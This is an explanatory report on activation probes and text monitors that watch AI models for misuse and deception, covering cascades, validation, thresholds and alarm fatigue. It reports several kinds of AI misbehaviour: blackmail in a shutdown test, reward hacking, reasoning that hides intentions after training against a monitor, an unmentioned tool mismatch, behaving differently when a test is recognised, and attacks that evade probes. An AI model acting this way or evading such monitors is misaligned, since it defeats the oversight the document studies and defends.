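Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on relatively short texts. The harmless examples included ordinary user traffic with personal information removed, and innocent security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The harmful ones included direct requests for help with an attack and synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short security examples.

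For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing a better design improved the results much more than choosing a better starting point. They also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It worked well but required 22 times the computing resources, because the activations of million-token prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

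The researchers compared monitors using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 6.18% for the mean-pooled linear probe. The chosen probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini.

The cheap probe and the expensive text monitor work best together in a cascade. The developer sets two thresholds for the probe. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. These differences in error are less certain than the saving,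 because the error ranges of most settings overlap and the researchers compared the settings on the test data.

Google DeepMind used these findings when it put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not public use, and the probes did worse on prompts rewritten to evade them. The study also covers only what users send. A probe that reads only prompts may catch someone asking for malware, but it can't catch a model that cheats on a task or hides something in its answer.

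Other developers use similar arrangements. In work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, now runs cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of research papers. OpenAI also uses probes as the bottom layer of the system that monitors its own staff's traffic, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

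### Reflection AI's probe

Alfano and colleagues' probe reads the model's reasoning, replies and actions as well as the user's requests. At each token, it compresses 5,120 activations into 64 numbers and uses them to update a running state of 128 numbers. It calculates the score from this state, so the same command can score differently depending on what the user asked for earlier.

The researchers divided 52,387 training conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. A language model labelled the chunks by working through a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy, and left a chunk unlabelled if the answers did not determine a label.

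They then compared the probe with several text monitors, including Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in the validation data, and got these results on new data:

| | Reflection's probe | Kimi K3 as text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
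| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The first row is the main result, but the difference between 94.1% and 92.6% would matter little to a surveillance system that counts alarms by session. The probe is better at finding the harmful part of a session, which is useful for interrupting the model or showing an investigator where to look. It also flags more harmless chunks, but most of these are in sessions that contain real misuse elsewhere, and when the researchers read some of them, many seemed to be harmful after all. With a stricter threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe did clearly better on whole sessions, catching 80.2% of the harmful ones compared with 64.9% for Kimi K3.

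Kimi K3, the text monitor, raised far fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary coding work. The two tests differed somewhat, because Kimi K3 evaluated each session as a whole while the probe scored every token.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. If the company had blocked every attack that the probe flagged by the end of the response, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

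These results do not show that activations contain evidence of misuse that is missing from the text. A language model produced the labels by reading the text, so the probe learned to reproduce judgements that a reader could make. It beat Kimi K3 partly because it had a million examples of this policy, while Kimi K3 had one set of instructions and a single attempt at each chunk. This limitation hardly matters for detecting misuse, where the aim is to make the same judgement early and with little compute, but it matters a great deal for detecting concealment, where the text may look innocent.

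How a developer labels the examples also affects what the probe is good at. In a matched comparison, probes trained on labelled chunks were much better at locating harm, while probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. A developer that wants to count alarms and investigate them may need both kinds of probe.

### Where the monitor runs

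In the published accounts, developers use small probes for continuous monitoring of live traffic and natural language autoencoders for audits before release. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers also used sparse autoencoder features to check the verbaliser's output. Goodfire's reward-hacking probes are meant mainly for training, where a developer could pause the run or repair a task that invites cheating.

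A live probe can run inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as a step in generation and can stop the model before it produces the next token. An asynchronous probe works on copies of the activations, so it doesn't delay the answer, but its alarm may come after the user has read the text. Lead alerts work in something like both ways, since the defibrillator changes its own settings at once and the clinic reads the transmitted alert later.

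Alfano and colleagues measured how much inline reading slowed text generation, with Beam running on four processors and 64 users connected. The probe scored each token before the user received it. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, the system produced 0.6% less text, but it used a quarter more hardware, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing was therefore the more efficient use of hardware, at least at this scale.

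A developer also has to decide what happens when the monitor is slow or broken. Khatri, of the company Wrynx, describes an open-source library for running probes that lets the operator set this explicitly. The operator gives an inline probe a time limit, say 250 milliseconds. If the probe hasn't returned a result by then, the system can either fail open, meaning the model continues unchecked, or fail closed, meaning the request stops. Khatri recommends failing open for monitors of quality, and failing closed where an unchecked answer would be worse than an interrupted one. After five timeouts or errors in a row, the library removes the time limit for that probe and logs a warning, so that a faulty probe doesn't keep triggering the fallback at every token.

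Serving systems complicate this further because they process many users' requests in one batch. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch. After a probe triggers a stop, the model will usually produce at least one more token.

Asynchronous probes can fall behind too. The library queues activations for the probe, and when the queue is full it can either discard some or slow the model down. Khatri tested this with GPT-2 on a laptop, using a probe deliberately slowed to take about twice as long per token as the model. When the library discarded the oldest activations, the model kept its speed but the probe missed 529 of 1,008 readings. When it discarded none, the model ran at less than half its normal speed.

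Discarded readings affect surveillance as well as individual sessions. If a probe misses half the tokens during busy hours, it may miss a short harmful passage altogether, and the alarm rate may fall even though neither the users nor the model has changed. The library counts the readings it discards, and a developer would need to record that count alongside the number of alarms.

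## Testing whether the measurement can be trusted

A probe can run on every token and still measure the wrong thing. The classifier behind the 400 alarms separated honest from deceptive answers in a laboratory, and researchers have to check that it does the same in customers' sessions. This check, called validation, requires examples that were not used to train the probe, including some from conditions unlike those of its training. If the probe is supposed to detect something the model does, researchers also need to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The hardest part is deciding which is right when the probe's output differs from a human reader's judgement.

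### What would settle a disagreement

A laboratory can inspect a removed defibrillator lead for a crack, but there is no physical part that can confirm a probe's reading of deception. The labels used to test the probe usually come from people or another language model, so the test measures agreement with the labeller. Labellers make mistakes, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some labels in their own test data are wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe will appear wrong 5% of the time, and a probe that has learned the labeller's mistakes will score higher than the perfect one.

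A second expert can check a misuse label by reading the request. Deception is harder to check because it also depends on what was happening inside the model, which the text may not show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. They also told the model to report results accurately. It answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

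The answer was right, but the user would wrongly assume the tool had produced it. The researchers' natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied mainly on that result. Two careful people could still label this session differently, and a probe would learn whichever label it was given.

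Researchers have some partial substitutes for examining the removed lead. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and often before anything in the prompt pointed to it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Because the data existed independently of the autoencoder, this check comes close to finding the crack in the lead, but it works only when a fault has a cause that the developer can trace.

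Developers can also test the measurement by planting a fault in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Because they knew the hidden objective, they could check whether an investigation had found it. AI agents equipped with the autoencoder could find the objective without seeing the training data. But the result depended on which layer's activations the autoencoder read. One that read a layer just before the middle of the model picked up the objective, while one two-thirds of the way through picked up only some of the resulting habits. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

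### Unseen examples and changed conditions

The basic precaution is to keep some labelled examples out of training and test the probe on those. This exposes a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a quirk shared by all the examples, because the held-out ones have the quirk too.

Kramár and colleagues therefore deliberately made their test data different. They trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They set the alarm thresholds using ordinary non-coding prompts, then counted false alarms on coding prompts.

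Prompt length caused the worst failures. The probes had been trained only on short prompts, and the simplest one missed nearly every long attack. Another experimental design flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts, which might be tolerable, but also 82.14% of harmless long ones. A developer that tested only short prompts could have deployed either probe without noticing these failures.

Averaging over short windows largely solved the problem of length, but other changes in conditions still caused trouble:

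| Test | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten to evade detection missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
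| Innocent security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though it had been trained on such attacks. The figures for innocent conversations are unreliable because the test probably contained only 61 such conversations. Every figure is a multiple of 1/61, and 11.48% would be seven conversations.

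Determined users, and perhaps models themselves, may be able to evade probes. Against attacks rewritten to evade detection, the chosen probe did only slightly better than the simple one, while the text monitor missed half as many. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Unlike a cracked conductor in a medical device, people can adapt to monitoring, so an alarm count is likely to be least accurate for the users a developer most wants to find.

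The choice of test conditions also affects which probe gets deployed. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes for each design and kept one, but another of the 100 often did much better on the test data. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them closer to that probe.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting a pattern that accompanies the behaviour but does not cause it. This is tolerable when monitoring for misuse, because a request for malware is harmful whatever the activations do next. It matters more when monitoring for concealment, because if the pattern plays no part in producing the deceptive answer, an update could remove either the pattern or the deception and leave the other.

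Researchers can check the measurement by changing the activations and looking at the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to refer to a mouse and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, as in their experiment with odd and even numbers. When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

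The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. Replacing the activations, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme. So an intervention may have no effect because the researchers chose the wrong layer. In the experiment where Opus 4.6 chose odd or even numbers, the outcome depended on small details of the prompt and of the computer's arithmetic, and the experiment did not seem to work on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public.

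Even a successful intervention does not show that the probe is labelled correctly. If adding the pattern labelled "deception" makes the model lie more often, the pattern may still represent role-play. To tell the two apart, the developer would need to test the probe on some sessions that contain role-play without deception and others that contain deception without role-play.

### Awareness of being tested

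An internal reading can be useful even when nobody can verify it directly. The best example so far concerns models that recognise safety tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will do better before release than afterwards, which is a strong argument for continuing to monitor it in use. Developers have mostly detected this awareness when the model wrote about it, but a model could recognise a test without writing so.

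In one of Anthropic's tests, the model works in a simulated company and learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers see whether it blackmails him. In one session, Claude neither blackmailed Kyle nor mentioned a test, but Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* produced a description of its activations that included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

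Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same awareness of being tested in 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Seven evaluations tested for misconduct and nine for ability. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each session's responses and had a language model judge whether each token's description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the session as aware. By this measure, more than 5% of sessions were aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in writing. The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which it did so in more than 5% of sessions.

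The researchers used 5% because two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) had also counted as aware, and they treated this as the approximate noise level. Both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool had picked up something relevant. But 50 sessions are too few to establish the noise level, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The rule for counting a session is also sensitive to small errors. If the judging model wrongly flagged just one description in 1,000, the share of sessions it flagged by mistake would be

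1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

The rule can also miss real awareness. If the relevant pattern appeared on 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. The blackmail test showed less awareness in the activations than in writing, probably because the written remark took up a small part of a long response and the sample often missed it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. They took the pattern that separates a prompt announcing a test from a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding this pattern to the activations raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to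 make them more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a request from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that the tool detects awareness that the model does not state, but they do not show that its percentages are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. That may be enough for surveillance, which mostly compares one week or one model version with another. The company with the 400 alarms could test its deception probe the same way, by building sessions in which deception is more or less likely and checking that the alarm rate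 rises and falls with that likelihood.

An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the session looked like a test. But the question might prompt it to notice signs of a test that it had missed during the session, and a deceptive model could lie.

### When written reasoning leaves things out

Internal readings would matter less if models always wrote down the reasoning behind their actions. Text monitors depend heavily on that written reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper about its model o3-mini, found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning could catch reward hacking far more effectively than one that saw only its actions and answers. The monitor could be less capable than the model it watched, as the older GPT-4o was.

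That advantage appears to be shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra, like Claude Mythos 5.2, reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

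Models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. A developer could have relied on that model's written reasoning for months before learning how easily the model could shape it.

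### Why training on a monitor can spoil it

If a monitor detects bad behaviour, a developer may be tempted to penalise, during training, whatever sets it off. *CoT Monitoring* tried this with written reasoning. A small amount of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but with enough of it they learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi explains this result and argues that developers should never train on the method they use to check whether a model is misbehaving.

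Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, gives figures for this effect. To estimate what training on written reasoning does, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, solutions that looked like reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, so anyone counting only those words would have seen a large apparent improvement.

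Assuming the last two figures describe the same kind of hack, they can be combined in a rough calculation. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. By the end there were 126, of which about 46 went unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks therefore roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less often.

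Google's case concerned text, not activations, so it does not show that penalizing a probe's score would have the same effect. It is still a worry, because training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty. The number of alarms might fall because the model has become less deceptive, or because its activations have shifted so that the probe's multipliers no longer match the pattern.

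A developer can unintentionally apply a weaker form of the same pressure, for instance by training ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest alarms. Goodfire suggests using probes to find and fix training tasks that encourage cheating, which seems safer because the probe's score never becomes part of the reward. The developer could also build a second probe from different examples and keep it out of all training decisions. If alarms from the first probe fell and those from the second did not, the developer would have reason to distrust the first.

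### Revalidation after a model changes

A technician recalibrates a pressure gauge by applying known pressures and comparing the readings with them. A probe needs a similar check after every model update, because further training changes the activations while the probe's multipliers stay the same.

In the earlier example, the alarm threshold was 0.7, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.85. Suppose an update raises every raw score by 0.3. A harmless session that used to peak at a raw score of 0.6 (0.65 after conversion) now peaks at 0.9 (0.71 after conversion) and sets off the alarm, even though the model may behave as before. If the company in the hypothetical case updated its model between the two weeks, a shift like this could explain why the alarms rose from 50 to 400.

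There is little evidence on how well internal measurements remain reliable after a model is updated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders transferred well between fine-tunes of a model, but they did not study this carefully. Their tool also produces descriptions rather than scores, and a description might stay accurate after a small shift that would push many of a probe's scores over a fixed threshold.

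A reasonable procedure for each new version would have six steps:

1. **Record the setup.** The developer saves the model version, the probe, the layer, the threshold and the settings of the serving software. The odd-number experiment suggests that small differences in arithmetic can change what a model does, so a change to the serving software should also trigger a check.
2. **Replay a reference set.** Both versions process the same saved sessions, some harmless and some harmful. Since the text is identical, any difference in the scores comes from the model or the way it runs.
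3. **Collect new sessions.** The saved sessions contain the old model's answers, which the new one might never write. The new version therefore produces its own, in long prompts, conversations of several turns and agent tasks. People label them without seeing the probe's scores.
4. **Repeat the harder tests.** The developer trains a copy of the new model to conceal something specific and checks that the probe notices. It also repeats the experiments that change the activations.
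5. **Keep, adjust or rebuild.** If the scores have shifted but still separate good sessions from bad ones, a new threshold may be enough. Otherwise the developer trains a new probe and tests it on examples that played no part in the earlier decisions.
6. **Compare the versions on live traffic.** For a time, the developer sends a small random share of sessions to the new version and the rest to the old one.

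The last step is necessary because a reference set cannot measure very low alarm rates. If a probe raised no alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 300 per million, which is far above the company's original rate of 50 per million.

Running the full procedure on every fine-tune would be too expensive for a developer that hosts thousands of them for its customers. The developer could instead replay the reference set for each one and carry out the other steps only when the scores shift by more than a preset limit. For an open-weight model, whoever runs the fine-tuned copy would have to do the checking, and the original developer cannot ensure that they do.

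The live comparison needs a lot of traffic, but a large developer has it. If the company sent 5% of a million weekly sessions to the new version, that version would handle 50,000 sessions and, at the old rate of 50 alarms per million, produce two or three alarms. At 400 per million, it would produce about 20. If the old version stayed near its usual rate in the same week, the company would know that the update had caused the rise, but not yet whether the model's behaviour had changed or only the probe's readings.

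## Setting the alarm threshold for a single session

The threshold of 0.7 in the earlier examples was arbitrary. Lowering it would catch more harmful sessions but also flag more harmless ones, and raising it would do the opposite. Only a probe that scored every harmful session above every harmless one would avoid this trade-off, and none of the probes described so far comes close.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

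Alfano and colleagues set the threshold of Reflection AI's cyber probe so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions, or 1% at a stricter setting. They counted by session because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless conversation. With 3,846 harmless sessions in the data, the 1% setting allowed 38 false alarms. The probe raised all 38, while the text monitor Kimi K3 raised only 23. Kimi K3 scores sessions in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so many sessions tie, and the next lower threshold would have put it over the limit.

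On new data, moving from the 5% setting to the 1% setting reduced the share of harmless sessions flagged from 5.44% to 0.98%, but it also reduced the share of harmful sessions caught from 94.1% to 80.2%. The probe's detection rate fell most for passages in which the model gave harmful help, from 92.4% to 62.3%. For harmful requests, it fell from 94.7% to 71.4%.

The false positive rate at a fixed threshold varies with the type of session. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from Reflection's synthetic attack campaign, 6.9% of those from real deployments and 19.3% of those supplied by the security company Gray Swan (a very imprecise figure). On ordinary coding sessions it flagged 0.56%. A developer whose customers change from programmers to security testers could therefore get many more alarms even if the model, the probe and the amount of misuse stay the same.

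### Why most alarms can be false

A 5% false positive rate does not mean that 5% of alarms are false. That share also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions in which the problem is really present. If b is the base rate, d the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches and f the false positive rate, then

probability that an alarm is true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a developer handles 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its monitor catches 93.1% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones. Both rates are taken from the summary of Reflection's results. The monitor catches 931 of the 1,000 harmful sessions but also flags about 499,950 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 540 is true.

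The same probe looks far better on its test data, because 2,828 of the 6,282 test sessions were harmful. It caught 2,660 of these and flagged about 188 harmless sessions, so about 93% of its alarms were true.

The example treats both borrowed figures as rates per session, but the 93.1% is the share of harmful chunks caught, and the 5% is a target for the validation data. The table uses the session rates that Alfano and colleagues measured, again for 10 million sessions with 1 in 10,000 harmful.

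| Setting and type of harmless traffic | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% setting, main test data | 94.1% | 5.44% | 941 | 544,000 | 1 in 580 |
| 1% setting, main test data | 80.2% | 0.98% | 802 | 98,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 5% setting, ordinary coding | 94.1% | 0.56% | 941 | 56,000 | 1 in 60 |
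| 1% setting, ordinary coding | 80.2% | 0.09% | 802 | 9,000 | 1 in 12 |

The coding rows are probably closer to everyday use, since the main test data contain many difficult security conversations. But the coding rows combine detection rates from one test with false positive rates from another. The 0.09% false positive rate also comes from 3 flagged sessions out of 3,217, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27%. Across that range, the last entry would vary from 1 in 5 to 1 in 35.

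For half the alarms in the original example to be true, the monitor could raise only 931 false alarms in 9,999,000 harmless sessions, a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,700. To be 95% confident that the rate was this low, a developer would need to run about 32,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions at its stricter setting, but that result is compatible with a rate of 0.12%, or 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

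This assumes that the developer knows the base rate. It could estimate the rate of cyber misuse by having specialists label a random sample of sessions, although at 1 in 10,000 the sample would have to be very large. Nobody has a good estimate for deception. Suppose staff read 30 of the 400 flagged sessions and correctly judged all 30 to be harmless. Up to about 10% of the alarms, or 40, could still be true. The staff might also misjudge the sessions they read, since deception may leave no trace in the text.

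### Adding a second reviewer

A developer can check each alarm with a second method that is more accurate and more expensive than the probe. Suppose a language model reads the flagged sessions and passes on 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 838 of the 931 true alarms and 5,000 of the 499,950 false ones remain, so about 1 in 7 alarms is now true. But the system misses 162 of the 1,000 harmful sessions, up from the 69 the probe missed, because the language model filtered out 93 true alarms.

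This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, so that the reviewer is no more likely to flag a harmless session if the probe has flagged it too. That is probably too optimistic. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, and Google's chosen probe also did much worse on the security questions. A probe's false alarms are therefore likely to include many sessions that a language model also gets wrong. If the reviewer flagged 14% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 70,000 would remain, and only 1 alarm in 85 would be true.

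The reviewer's quality also affects where the developer should set the probe's threshold. With the reviewer from the example (90% and 1%), Reflection's probe would produce 847 true alarms and about 5,400 false ones at its 5% setting, and 722 and about 980 at its 1% setting. The looser setting finds 125 more harmful sessions, but people have to read about 4,500 more false alarms, and the language model has to read about 545,000 sessions instead of 99,000. A developer with plenty of computing power and a good reviewer would probably accept the extra reading for a severe harm.

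In this design the reviewer can only dismiss alarms, whereas Google's cascade can also catch some attacks that the probe would have missed, because the language model receives prompts that score on either side of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues began with a band of equal width above and below that threshold, then chose the two edges separately for more flexibility. They also found that sending more prompts to the language model eventually raised the error rate, because it began to overrule correct decisions by the probe. The error ranges overlap, so the best width for the band is hard to determine.

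### OpenAI's layers

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 has more stages. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people decide how to respond. OpenAI runs this system on its internal traffic to find misaligned behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents early enough for someone to intervene before an incident escalates.

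Using several stages can remove many false alarms, even if each stage is mediocre. Take the 931 true and 499,950 false alarms from the example, and suppose that each of three automated stages after the probe passes 90% of the true alarms it receives and 10% of the false ones. (These rates are invented, not OpenAI's.) People would receive about 679 true alarms and 500 false ones, so more than half would be true. But the system would have missed 321 of the 1,000 harmful sessions, because each stage can also dismiss true alarms. The assumption that the stages err independently is also harder to defend with four stages than with two, especially if the later ones use similar language models reading the same session.

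A developer can count its false alarms by checking the sessions it flagged, but misses are much harder to count. In the example with one reviewer, the probe misses 69 harmful sessions among the roughly 9.5 million it does not flag, or about 1 in 138,000. If staff read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions at random, they would have only about a 7% chance of finding a harmful one.

OpenAI tests its monitors by auditing current internal traffic, replaying recorded incidents, simulating attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors. Recorded incidents may be easier to detect than those nobody noticed, and a simulated attack may differ from what a model or an employee would really do. Audits could be more efficient if they concentrated on sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but they would then overlook failures that the probe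 cannot detect at all.

### Alarm fatigue

The calculations so far assume that the final human reader is perfect, but alarm fatigue in hospitals gives reason to doubt this. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range, and nurses hear so many harmless alarms that they may respond more slowly to all of them.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to study alarm fatigue in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They observed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the clinical alarms, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward were false or needed no action. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The study was observational,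 so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. A nurse with a heavy workload might be slow for other reasons, and an experienced nurse might reasonably ignore a monitor that had just given 80 useless alarms.

In intensive care, about 1 alarm in 8 needed action, which is close to the 1 in 7 that were true among those left after the second reviewer in the example. So a two-stage system that removes 99% of false alarms could leave its staff with about the same mix of true and false alarms as the intensive care nurses had. The comparison is loose, because someone reading saved sessions at a desk is not also caring for patients. At five minutes each, the 5,838 remaining alarms would still take one person about 12 working weeks, compared with about 20 years for the original 500,881.

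Tired readers miss more true alarms, so more alarms can mean fewer harmful sessions found. A developer could check for this by mixing known harmful sessions into the queue and recording how many its readers catch and how quickly. If readers caught a smaller share on busy days, the developer would have grounds to raise the threshold or hire more readers.

### Different thresholds for different responses

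How likely must harm be before the developer should act? A simple rule compares the costs of the two errors. If acting on a harmless session costs C, and failing to act on a harmful one costs M, the developer should act when the probability of harm is greater than

C / (C + M)

The table applies this rule to three responses, using invented values for the losses. Failing to act carries a loss of 100 units for a lesser harm, such as help with a minor fraud, and 10,000 units for a severe one, such as an attack on a hospital's computers.

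| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Minimum probability, lesser harm | Minimum probability, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the session for later analysis | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Have a person read it | 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Stop the session | 100 | 50% | 1% |

When the suspected harm is severe, an alarm from the probe alone, with a 0.19% chance of being true, would justify having a person read the session but not stopping it. After the second reviewer, the chance is about 14%, which is high enough to stop a session for severe harm but not for lesser harm. The red and yellow tiers of lead alerts follow similar reasoning about urgency.

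The rule assumes that the response prevents the harm, but saving a session can prevent harm only if someone later uses the record. Saving sessions also reduces users' privacy, and the loss grows with the number of sessions saved. Before applying the rule, a developer has to check labelled sessions from ordinary traffic to find out how often sessions with a given probe score are harmful, because the score is not a probability.

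Kramár and colleagues combined three error rates into a single number, weighting each by how serious the error was. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false positive rate on innocent security questions 2. They wanted to almost never flag ordinary users but could accept occasionally flagging someone who asked about security.

These weights apply to rates, not to individual sessions, so they do not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack. In the example, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 sessions, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is 100. Under the weights these are equally bad, so at this base rate preventing one missed attack justifies about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, it would justify only about 100. A developer that keeps its weights fixed while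 the base rate changes is therefore changing how much it values each user's inconvenience, perhaps without noticing.

Stopping a session also requires the alarm to come in time. Alfano and colleagues compared the first alarm in each harmful test session with the first chunk labelled harmful. At the 5% setting, the alarm came before that chunk in 279 sessions, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795 (28% of the harmful sessions), and 168 sessions had no alarm. A late alarm is nearly as good as an early one if the developer only wants a record, but it is less useful for stopping the session because the model may already have given some of the help. Lowering the threshold would make some alarms come earlier, but it would also stop more harmless sessions.

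A milder response is to steer the model towards a refusal and let the conversation continue. The probe's score should fall once the model is behaving safely, but with Reflection's probe this happens only partly. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in sessions that also contained harm, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions, although some of those chunks were probably mislabelled. A user who made one bad request could have later, legitimate requests blocked too.

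Persistent attackers are another reason not to rely on one threshold. Attackers got Beam to produce 77 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour they tried for. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe at its 5% setting missed at least one successful attack for 16 of those 77 kinds. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one miss. The developer could set a much lower threshold for saving sessions than for stopping them, then look for accounts that repeatedly come close to the higher one.

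## Detecting a rising alarm rate across many sessions

When most alarms are false, a single alarm is very weak evidence of a problem. The weekly total can still be useful, because similar traffic should produce about the same number of false alarms each week. If the number jumps, the model, its users or the monitor has probably changed. A jump can point to a fault even when staff cannot tell from any single session whether something went wrong.

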